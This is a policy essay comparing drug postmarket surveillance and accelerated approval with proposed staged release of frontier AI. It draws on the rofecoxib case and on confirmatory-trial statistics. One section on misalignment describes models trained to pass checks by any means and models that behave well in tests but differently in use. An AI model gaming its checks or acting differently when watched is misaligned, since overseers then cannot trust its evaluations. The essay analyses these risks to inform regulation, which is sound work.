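# Postmarket surveillance and conditional approval as ways to demonstrate AI safety

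## What are postmarket surveillance and conditional approval, and why propose them for AI?

Postmarket surveillance, usually called pharmacovigilance when applied to medicines, is the collection and analysis of safety information about a product after a regulator has allowed it onto the market. Conditional approval lets a maker market a product on the condition that it produces further evidence, and the regulator can withdraw approval if that evidence is unsatisfactory or is never produced. Both practices developed in drug regulation, where officials have to decide whether to approve a medicine before all its effects can be known. Researchers, officials and legislators have since proposed similar regulation for artificial intelligence, especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

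### Approval on incomplete evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines may go on sale in the United States. In *Step 5*, part of a guide for patients, the agency says it is impossible to have complete safety information about a drug when it is approved, and expects to learn more over the months and years the drug is on sale. This is largely because trials are limited in size. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the studies behind an application often cover only a few hundred or a few thousand people over a fairly short time.

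Take a trial of 3,000 patients and a harm that strikes 1 patient in 10,000. Each patient has a 0.9999 chance of escaping the harm. The chance that all 3,000 escape it is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, which comes to about 0.74. The chance that the trial shows even one case is therefore

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3000} \approx 1 - 0.74 = 0.26$$

or about 26%. Even this flatters the trial. If half the patients belong to a control group and never take the drug, the figure drops to about 14%. A single case would also prove little, since people in trials fall ill for all sorts of reasons. For a 95% chance of seeing one case, the company would have to give the drug to roughly 30,000 people. Yet if a million people take it once it is on sale, about 100 of them will suffer the harm, and many of those million will have other illnesses, or take other medicines, that the trial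 never covered.

Companies run their trials in a standard sequence. The numbers below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, the clinical research part of the same guide.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers want to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | What dose the body tolerates; acute side effects |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More on side effects; early evidence on efficacy |
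| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific population; most of the safety data |
| IV | Several thousand patients | Begins after approval | How safe the drug is once on the market |

By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs in Phase I move on to Phase II, about a third of those reach Phase III, and 25 to 30% of those go further, so six or seven in every hundred get through all three phases. The 3,000 patients in the worked example are the top of the Phase III range, so some drugs reach the market after being tested on considerably fewer people.

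### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as releasing it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Required testing without this veto is not approval regulation. For example, a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required AI developers to report certain test results to officials but gave the government no veto.

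Combining the two changes how firms behave. The regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would, so the firm does more testing and does it the way the regulator prefers. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn the most from their newest products, so even a company with a profitable drug on the market needs the regulator's good opinion for the next one.

A company needs the FDA's permission before it gives a new drug to its first human volunteer, and the agency can put the trial on hold if it would expose participants to unreasonable risk. Phases I to III and the marketing decision all come before authorisation. After authorisation, the agency can order Phase IV studies, collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and companies, inspect factories, change the warnings on the label, or take the drug off the market.

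These later tools are weaker in practice. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA's power peaks just before a drug enters the market, when the company wants approval that only the agency can give. Once the drug is in commercial use, according to the report, the agency's ability to act and its record of acting successfully both drop significantly.

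American drug law began with postmarket surveillance, the weaker safeguard, and Congress added premarket review because surveillance alone had failed to prevent deaths. Under a 1906 statute, the government could seize a dangerous drug only once it was on sale. The National Academies' *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) recounts that after a medicine called elixir of sulfanilamide killed a number of patients in 1937, Congress in 1938 required manufacturers to submit proof of safety before marketing. Manufacturers did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962.

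Under conditional approval, a regulator allows a product onto the market with less evidence than usual and requires the company to provide the rest later. The US version for drugs is accelerated approval, which the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* lists among several mechanisms for speeding up medicines that treat serious diseases or address unmet needs. Accelerated approval relies on a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in measure such as tumour shrinkage, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial.

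### Who has compared AI with drugs

The comparison reached the US Congress in 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. The same year, the government's National AI Advisory Committee made a narrower request for an adverse event reporting system modelled on the FDA's. Carpenter and Ezell cite both. The phrase "an FDA for AI" tends to hide the difference between Marcus's proposal, which borrows the FDA's approval process, and the committee's, which borrows its postmarket surveillance.

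The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. It thinks FDA methods work best for particular applications of AI, where someone can say what the product is for and check whether it does it. They work much less well for general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance all the harms such a model might cause. The institute also reports that opponents such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson think pre-market approval of algorithms would lead to technological stagnation.

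US officials took up the idea in 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said in May that future AI systems should go through a process and be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). A milder executive order followed in June. It set up federal vetting of the most advanced systems for national security risks, for up to a month before release, but developers could decline to take part (Fortune, 2026). That summer, at the government's request, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 model first to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, treats this sequence as de facto government approval. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders did not know what had made such models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

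Cato dislikes vetting in general, but its complaint is fair. A limited release followed by a decision superficially resembles conditional approval, but outsiders cannot tell whether the decision rested on evidence from the limited stage unless the requirements for that stage are published.

Proposals have since become more concrete. In October the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. By early December, Congress had before it three serious bills or drafts on frontier AI that would each let the government block dangerous models, though none was law. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. That same week, the Future of Life Institute,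 a campaign group, proposed its own legislation, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which starts from the observation that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release.

Hassett's wording sets a higher standard than drug regulators meet. The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the known benefits outweigh the known risks, which is not proof of safety, and it continues to monitor the drug once it is on sale. For AI, the evidence of safety falls even further short of proof, mainly because of misalignment.

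### Misalignment and the limits of testing

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It can arise because developers shape a model's aims indirectly, through training. They adjust the model until its outputs score well on some measure, and several different aims can produce the same good scores. For example, a model trained to make software pass a set of checks may learn to write sound software, or it may learn to get past the checks by any available means. Models with these two aims will look alike as long as writing sound software is the easiest way to pass. They will behave differently later, when they have more powers or meet a situation that training did not cover.

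Tests before release can sometimes expose misalignment. In October 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved its newest model after testing because of concerns about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. But no test can currently certify that misalignment is absent. Testers can try only a tiny share of the situations a general-purpose model will encounter, and they choose from the ones they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial regulators' stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

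Even testers with unlimited imagination would face a harder problem. Training may encourage an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in actual use, a concern that Carpenter and Ezell take from several earlier papers. A drug molecule, by contrast, affects the liver the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. If a model can tell testing from use, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use, and more tests of the same kind will not help. Studying the internal workings of models directly might avoid this problem, but when Carpenter and Ezell wrote, much of that research was on small models, and it was unclear how much it could reveal about the behaviour of large ones.

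### Letting use supply the proof

Adopting postmarket surveillance and conditional approval for AI would mean releasing a system in stages. The developer first opens the system to a few users, or with few powers, while people watch what it does. If the record is good, the regulator permits wider use or greater powers, and if it is bad, the regulator withdraws permission. This is proposed as a middle course for when nobody can prove a system safe before release, since requiring proof would in effect ban the system and dropping the requirement would release it to everyone at once. At its most ambitious, staged release is meant to build up the missing proof of safety over time.

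One argument for conditional approval with postmarket surveillance is that drug regulators already approve drugs on incomplete evidence, so the principle is familiar. Real use also includes odd requests, careless users and strange combinations of software that testers don't think to set up. Limits at each stage keep early failures small, at least when their size depends on how many people use the system or what it has permission to do. The developer has a reason to gather evidence honestly and quickly, since the next stage depends on it. Systems will go into use in any case, and surveillance means that somebody records what happens when they do.

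The argument depends on the word "proof", though, and monitoring can have two quite different uses. It can find harms so that somebody can correct them, or it can demonstrate that a system is safe.

A regulator can detect a harm even from incomplete reports. Suppose again that a million people take the drug that injures 1 in 10,000, and that doctors report only one case in twenty. The regulator will receive reports of about five of the hundred cases. That may be enough for a signal, a pattern in the reports that suggests a harm and justifies an investigation. The regulator doesn't need to know exactly how many people took the drug, and can tolerate false alarms, because it investigates the signal afterwards.

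Suppose the regulator receives no reports at all. If doctors recognised and reported every case, the absence of reports from a million patients would be excellent evidence that the drug causes this harm far less often than 1 time in 10,000. But if nobody knows what share of cases doctors report, the drug could be harmless, or it could be harming patients without anyone having made the connection. To demonstrate safety from an uneventful record, an investigator has to know the exposure (the amount of use over which harms would have shown up), that someone would have noticed those harms, and that future use will resemble the past.

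Drug regulators mostly use different methods to find unexpected harms and to confirm benefits. They look for harms with side-effect reports, and they ask for a confirmatory trial to show that a conditionally approved drug benefits patients. Much of the case for monitoring AI after release is also about finding harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. The reports are meant to help warn users, develop better practice and inform later regulation. These aims are sensible, but a reporting system can serve them without showing that a model is safe.

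Finding a harm early may be enough if people can repair it or compensate for it. A user who lost data gets it back, the developer changes the model, and fewer people are harmed the next time. This kind of correction doesn't work for an irreversible failure, because nobody can restore the previous state, whatever they learn from the failure. Monitoring would have to either detect a precursor, which is a lesser event that shares part of the causal path to the catastrophe, or show, from a record without a catastrophe, that one won't happen.

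## How does drug monitoring find harms that trials missed?

Most monitoring of medicines starts with spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, pharmacists and patients send in reports when they suspect that a drug has harmed someone. In the United States these reports are voluntary, but drug companies must by law pass on the ones they receive. Regulators search the reports for signals that a drug may be causing harm, then use health records or new studies to find out whether a signal is real.

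### From one report to a new label

Suppose a 45-year-old woman starts taking a new arthritis drug and six weeks later is hospitalized with liver failure. Her doctor rules out viruses and alcohol, wonders whether the drug is the cause, and calls the manufacturer. Its safety staff can open a case once they have a patient, a person reporting, a suspected drug and a reaction. They then ask for details such as the dose, the dates, her other medicines, and whether her liver recovered after she stopped taking the drug. If the reaction is serious and the label doesn't mention it, US rules give the company 15 days to send the case to the FDA. The doctor could also have reported the case directly to the FDA.

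The case then goes into a database. On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). According to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, it replaces separate systems for drugs, vaccines and animal products. The FDA conceded at the launch that the old systems were fragmented and had created blind spots. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency runs the EudraVigilance database, and a committee of experts from the member states assesses its signals. Many countries also send their reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's international database. Coders file each reaction under a standard medical term, so that "hepatic failure" from one hospital and "liver shut down" from another count as the same reaction.

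Reviewers give a case more weight if the reaction faded when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they restarted it. They usually want several such cases, or a statistical pattern, before they call a suspected harm a signal. The FDA posts potential signals on a public page, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. A listing means that the agency is investigating a possible risk, not that it has concluded the drug is responsible.

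Investigators read the individual cases, remove duplicates, recheck the trial data and look for a biological mechanism. If they conclude that the drug probably caused the harm, the agency can have the company add a warning to the label. It can also have doctors test patients' livers regularly, restrict who may receive the drug, or end its sale.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Nobody can spot every pattern in hundreds of thousands of reports by reading them, so statisticians use disproportionality analysis. They compare the share of a drug's reports that concern one reaction with that reaction's share of the reports on all other drugs. Suppose the database holds 1,000 reports on the arthritis drug, and 40 of them, including the woman's, concern liver failure.

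| | Liver failure | Any other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 498,000 | 500,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{40/1{,}000}{2{,}000/500{,}000} = \frac{0.04}{0.004} = 10$$

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, meaning reports of liver failure divided by reports of anything else:

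$$\text{ROR} = \frac{40/960}{2{,}000/498{,}000} \approx 10.4$$

The two figures are close because liver failure makes up only a small share of the reports in either row. If liver failure were as common in this drug's reports as in reports for other drugs, it would have appeared in 4 of the drug's 1,000 reports.

Chance affects the PRR more when there are few reports. With 40 reports of liver failure, the 95% confidence interval around the PRR runs from about 7.4 to 13.6. A drug with 2 liver failures among 50 reports would also have a PRR of 10, but its interval would run from about 2.6 to 39. Many agencies therefore use methods that move ratios based on few reports closer to 1, and they flag a drug only if the low end of the adjusted range is still above a threshold.

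Both ratios count reports, not patients, so neither is a rate of harm. The 40 reports of liver failure would amount to one for every thousand users if 40,000 people had taken the arthritis drug, and one for every hundred thousand if 4 million had, but the PRR would be 10 in both cases. The PRR can also change when the number of liver failures doesn't. If patients sent in another 1,000 reports about nausea, liver failure's share of the drug's reports would drop to 2% and the PRR to 5. A PRR of 10 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely.

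### Missing reports and late ones

Most suspected reactions never reach a regulator. The usual estimate comes from a 2006 systematic review by Hazell and Shakir, which compared spontaneous reports with the reactions found by closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, the review estimated that 94% of reactions went unreported.

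The share of cases that go unreported varies widely, so a regulator can't correct for underreporting by assuming a constant rate. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* also describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada's reporting programme had received reports of only 4% of the 674 episodes that occurred over six years. At one Australian centre, staff had filed reports for 71.6% of cases among 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Forty reports would represent about 56 cases at the Australian rate and 1,000 at the Canadian rate.

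Many adverse drug reactions go unreported because nobody suspects the drug, and others because busy doctors skip the paperwork. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a small survey in which 50 of 132 health professionals admitted they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. Of the 132, 55 had never filed a report, and 43 of those said they would have if they had ever recognised a suspected reaction. Any who treated patients for years without suspecting a reaction probably overlooked some.

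Publicity can increase reports of a harm that is already known. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched VigiBase for reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in September 2004. They used a ratio adjusted for small numbers, with 2 as the threshold for a signal. The ratio passed 2 only in the last quarter of 2004, too late to protect patients, then climbed to 48 in 2006 and reached 48 again in 2008. Of the 2,422 reports, 93% were sent in after the withdrawal about heart attacks that had happened before it. Patadia and colleagues blame publicity, and suggest that lawyers may have encouraged some of the reports.

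### Health records and the missing denominator

Regulators can avoid some of these problems through active surveillance, which means looking for harm in records that exist whether or not anyone suspects a drug. A pharmacy or insurer records who received a medicine and when, and a hospital records who came in with a heart attack. Researchers can link these records to count the harms and add up the exposure, usually in patient-years (one patient taking the drug for one year).

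The FDA set up its Sentinel System for this purpose in 2008. By 2016, Patadia and colleagues note, it covered medical and pharmacy data on 178 million health plan members. The database is distributed, so insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the same query from the FDA, and return the results for the agency to combine.

Suppose such a query finds 12 liver failures in 20,000 patient-years on the arthritis drug, and 6 in 100,000 patient-years among similar patients on an older one. The rates are 0.6 and 0.06 per 1,000 patient-years. The ratio is again 10, but this time it compares rates of harm. The regulator can also subtract one rate from the other to find that the new drug accounts for roughly one extra liver failure in every 1,850 patient-years, and weigh that against the drug's benefits. Spontaneous reports cannot supply that number. A lack of cases is also informative,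 because the records show how many patients took the drug and for how long, and would include a liver failure if one occurred.

The weakness of this method is that the patients being compared may not be similar. Doctors choose who gets a new drug, and they may give it to sicker people, which makes the drug look worse than it is. Researchers try to correct for this by matching patients on age, sex and medical history, but they can match only on what the records contain. Mild reactions often go unrecorded because the patient never sees a doctor about them. Spontaneous reports remain useful because they can capture some of these reactions, and because a doctor can describe something strange that no analyst would have thought to look for.

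### Studies after approval

When reports and records leave a question open, the regulator can ask for a Phase IV study. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* distinguishes postmarketing requirements, which companies must carry out under a statute or regulation, from postmarketing commitments, which companies agree to voluntarily in writing. The agency can require a company to investigate a known serious risk, study a drug in children, or run the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval depends on.

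Companies have often been slow to finish these studies. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) tracked the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. According to the figures that Carpenter and Ezell quote, by 2013 companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments (31%) and submitted another 8 for review.

The newest official figures look better, but a study counts as "on schedule" as long as the company hasn't missed a date in its original timetable, even if nobody has begun the study. By that measure, 1,147 of 1,636 open requirements (70%) and 307 of 386 open commitments (80%) were on schedule at the end of September 2024, according to *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026). Companies had yet to begin 87% of the requirements set in fiscal 2024.

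A more useful measure is how many of the studies set in a given year are finished. Of the 316 requirements that the FDA set in fiscal 2018, companies had completed 112 (35%) six years later, and 75 (24%) were running late. They did better with that year's voluntary commitments, fulfilling 69 out of 100. In total, they had completed 181 of 416 studies (44%), a somewhat higher share than for the 2008 studies, though the 2018 studies had an extra year. The FDA also doesn't always know how a study is going. In fiscal 2024, companies owed it 537 annual progress reports on conventional drugs and did not submit 62 of them that year.

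In July 2026, a study by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues reported a much higher completion rate. It examined 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 and found that companies had completed 76 of 88 postmarketing trials, or 86% (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*). This is compatible with the lower rate because the study counted a small set of safety and efficacy trials, while the FDA sets about 300 requirements of all kinds every year. Companies published 94% of the completed efficacy trials but only 75% of the safety trials, so doctors are less likely to learn what a safety trial found.

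### Rofecoxib

The best-known failure of drug monitoring involved a harm that a trial had already detected. Merck sold rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, as Vioxx and hoped it would be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999. In the VIGOR trial, researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or to naproxen, one of the older drugs. Over a median of nine months, 56 patients on rofecoxib had ulcers, bleeding or similar problems, compared with 121 on naproxen. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

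The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000. Patients taking rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen, but the trial had no placebo group, so rofecoxib might have caused heart attacks or naproxen might have prevented them. Merck's researchers took the second view, although naproxen would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks to explain the whole difference.

Their article, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November, also left out three of the 20 heart attacks. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), reported a memorandum showing that at least two of the authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. The omission made the danger seem confined to patients who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Among everyone else, 12 patients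 on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 in the other group, but the article's data included only 9 of the 12. Even the true difference in that subgroup was compatible with chance, but the difference across the whole trial was not. Overall, the risk of a heart attack was 5 times as high on rofecoxib, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.

FDA staff wrote two reports on possible heart problems in February 2001. Outside scientists urged the agency to demand further safety trials, but it only asked Merck to add precautions to the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The label warning came in April 2002, nearly two years after the FDA had received the VIGOR results.

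The APPROVe trial finally settled whether rofecoxib raised cardiovascular risk, though it was designed to test Merck's hope that the drug might prevent bowel polyps. Researchers assigned 2,586 people with a history of polyps to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or to a placebo. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92. Because the comparison was with a placebo, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference this time. The trial's safety board recommended stopping early, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

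By the time Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, more than 80 million people had taken it. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States alone, many of them fatal. They started from 106.7 million US prescriptions and applied the relative risks from Merck's trials (5 for high doses, 2 for standard ones) to the usual rate of heart attacks in similar patients.

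The estimate is rough and may well be too high. The same team studied 1.4 million painkiller users in California and found smaller effects. The odds of serious heart disease were 3.58 times as high on high doses of rofecoxib as on celecoxib, a rival drug, and 1.47 times as high on standard doses. Using those ratios would cut the estimated toll by almost half, which would still leave tens of thousands of people.

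Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, mention a possible worldwide figure of 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes, calculated by multiplying all 80 million users by APPROVe's excess of 16 per 1,000 patients. But APPROVe's patients were meant to take the drug every day for three years, and many ordinary users took it only when they were in pain, so this figure is much less credible.

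So many cases escaped notice because doctors couldn't tell which ones rofecoxib had caused. At the rates seen in APPROVe, if 1,000 patients take rofecoxib for a year, about 15 will have a heart attack, a stroke or another clotting event, and about 8 of the 15 would have had one anyway. No examination can identify the other 7. The patients are mostly elderly, many have high blood pressure, and Patadia and colleagues point out that rheumatic disease is itself a strong risk factor for heart trouble. A doctor can therefore explain the event without suspecting the drug, and has no reason to report it to a regulator. VigiBase contained no report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspected drug until late 2003. Spontaneous reporting works best for rare and strange harms, such as liver failure in a healthy 45-year-old, which makes a doctor look for a cause. But a small increase in a common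 illness can injure far more people.

Health records could have revealed rofecoxib's heart attack risk much sooner. In databases covering 30 million Europeans, Patadia and colleagues found 49 heart attacks among rofecoxib users in 2000, over about 5,600 patient-years of use. By the third quarter of that year, the heart attack rate was 4.5 times as high during use of the drug as without it.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried a different method on British records. They took 3,210 rofecoxib users who had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure, and compared the three months before the event with earlier three-month periods for the same person. Because each patient serves as their own comparison, fixed traits such as sex and genes cancel out. The patients were exposed to rofecoxib in 42% of the periods just before the event and in 29% of the earlier ones. This method would have revealed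 the link between rofecoxib and these events two years after the drug went on sale, a year sooner than a conventional comparison with other patients.

These studies make monitoring look somewhat more effective than it would have been at the time, because the researchers already knew which drug and which illness to examine. A regulator in 2000 would have had to scan thousands of combinations and investigate many false alarms. Patadia and colleagues did not correct for differences between users and non-users, and they estimate that waiting for data would have delayed detection by six months to a year. The British method exaggerates the risk while a drug's sales are growing, as they usually are in its first two years.

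An earlier signal would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Merck and the FDA had the VIGOR results in 2000 and accepted the comforting explanation that naproxen, the comparison drug, had prevented heart attacks. Records comparing rofecoxib users with people who took neither drug would have made that explanation much harder to defend, and I think that would have been their main benefit.

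### What lets the system learn

Drug monitoring was slow, but it reached the right answer about rofecoxib. It could do so because medicines harm patients separately. Millions of people took the drug, and one person's heart attack had no effect on whether the next person had one. Researchers could therefore treat each patient as a separate test of the drug's safety, and compare 46 events in one group with 26 in another. If a single failure could have injured everyone at once, researchers would have had no second group to compare, and the answer would have come too late to protect anyone.

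The harm was also limited to people who took the tablets and did not grow by itself, so the toll rose roughly in line with sales. More people died with each month of delay, but a late decision still protected everyone who would have started the drug afterwards.

A 25 mg tablet, meanwhile, contained the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, and in Utrecht as in California, so evidence from one place and year applied to the others. According to Carpenter and Ezell, regulators can pool the experiences of thousands of patients only if both the product and the experiences are comparable.

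Finally, both Merck and the FDA could stop sales of rofecoxib. Merck acted before the FDA forced it to, but either could have ended nearly all use within weeks, because the drug came from one company and reached patients through pharmacies. Ending sales was enough, even though tablets that patients had already swallowed could not be recalled. In the European databases, heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib stopped after 2004 because no one was still taking it.

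## How does accelerated approval work, and are its promised trials done?

Accelerated approval began as a response to the HIV crisis. People with AIDS were dying while companies ran the long trials that the FDA required, and patients pressed for earlier access to new drugs. In 1992 the agency issued a regulation that let companies sell a drug for a serious disease once they had shown an effect on a surrogate endpoint, provided they then ran a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefited.

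Congress later wrote accelerated approval into law. The statute, quoted in the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), requires the surrogate to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA must also consider how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have other treatments. Each approval covers one use of a drug, known as an indication. If the confirmatory trial succeeds, the FDA converts the indication to traditional approval. If the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the indication, though the drug may stay on sale for other uses.

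*FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes a recent example. The FDA granted Zepzelca accelerated approval in June 2020 because the drug shrank tumours in patients whose cancer had grown despite chemotherapy. For the confirmatory trial, researchers randomly assigned 724 such patients to Zepzelca, to a lower dose of Zepzelca plus another drug, or to standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone, 10.9 months on the combination and 10.7 months on chemotherapy. The manufacturer agreed to give up the approval for these patients, and the FDA withdrew it on 30 September 2026, more than six years after granting it. Zepzelca remains on sale as a maintenance treatment at an earlier stage of the disease, a use supported by a separate trial.

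The European Union has a similar arrangement, called conditional marketing authorisation, for medicines that meet an unmet need but whose clinical data are still incomplete. The main difference is that a European authorisation expires after one year unless the company applies for renewal and regulators review the evidence again, while an American accelerated approval continues until the FDA ends it. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026) contrasts this mandatory renewal with the FDA's reliance on its power to withdraw approval.

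### Surrogate endpoints

Surrogates save time because researchers can measure them early and in few patients. Tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so researchers can give a new drug to a single group and count how many tumours shrink over the next few months. To show that a drug lengthens life, they need a comparison group and must wait until enough patients have died. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer indications that the FDA first approved on this pathway and later converted to full approval. The original trials had a median of 143 patients, and 69% of them had no comparison group.

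A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. People with nicotine-stained fingers get more lung cancer, but washing their hands won't protect them. A treatment has to work through the surrogate, so that changing the surrogate changes the outcome, as Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a report for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their price. For a few surrogates, such as LDL cholesterol in heart disease, researchers have shown this causal link so thoroughly that the FDA accepts them for traditional approval. Accelerated approval is for surrogates without that evidence.

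Alzheimer's disease shows how badly a plausible surrogate can mislead. Many researchers believe amyloid plaques in the brain start the damage, so a drug that clears plaque should slow the decline in memory and thinking. Companies have tested eight plaque-clearing antibodies in large trials. According to ICER, the drugs had a strong effect on plaque, but only two showed any sign of slowing the decline.

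The most disputed of these antibodies was Biogen's Aduhelm. The FDA's outside advisers voted against traditional approval because the clinical evidence was weak. The agency then switched to the accelerated pathway and approved the drug in June 2021 because it cleared plaque, and three of the advisers resigned. Regulators normally rely on a surrogate because clinical results would take too long, but the FDA already had clinical results for Aduhelm, and they were poor. Biogen dropped the drug and cancelled its confirmatory trial in 2024, citing business priorities, so the trial never established whether the drug helped patients. Leqembi, a rival that also clears plaque, went from accelerated to traditional approval in about six months because its confirmatory trial was nearly complete when the drug first went on sale.

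### How many drugs are confirmed

The most widely quoted figures come from Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. All of them worked for the drug company Amgen, and they defend the pathway. They counted 278 accelerated approvals. The FDA had converted half of these (139) to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years.

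| Approved in | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending | Median years to conversion | Median years to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

"Half" makes the record look worse than it is, because 77 of the 107 pending drugs had been on the market for less than 3.2 years. The FDA had converted 81% of the 171 approvals with a final decision. IntuitionLabs cites a later count of 344 approvals through the end of 2024, with 189 converted, 45 withdrawn and 110 pending.

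The last two columns are more troubling. Drugs approved before 2012 that eventually lost approval had kept it for about ten years, while the successful ones converted to full approval in about four. Companies have every reason to submit good results quickly, but a company with a doubtful drug keeps earning money from it until the question is settled. Tibau and colleagues found a similar pattern even among cancer drugs that succeeded. Those that lengthened survival in the confirmatory trial converted in a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. The times in the table's bottom row look short partly because the slowest cases from that decade were still unresolved when Beakes-Read and colleagues counted.

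The number of late trials depends on whether they are measured against their original or revised completion dates. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 drugs had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those were past their original completion date, some by more than five years. Beakes-Read and colleagues looked at the 30 drugs that had been pending for longer than 3.2 years and classed only three as delinquent and 22 as on time, but the FDA had agreed to move the dates for 12 of those 22. Some of those changes were reasonable, such as those made because of pandemic delays, but patients were still taking an unproven drug for longer than the FDA had planned.

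The FDA defends accelerated approval by arguing that very few drugs stay unproven indefinitely. According to Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*, the agency said that 6% of products that had held accelerated approval for at least a decade were still unproven. Some of the unproven products are antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which researchers cannot test properly unless there is an outbreak.

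Conversion doesn't always mean that patients live longer. In the cohort that Tibau and colleagues studied, 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed a survival benefit. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement. More of the drugs probably extend life than these trials show, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which narrows the gap in survival. Even so, many conversions were based on a lesser benefit, such as more time before the tumour grew.

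### The 2022 reform

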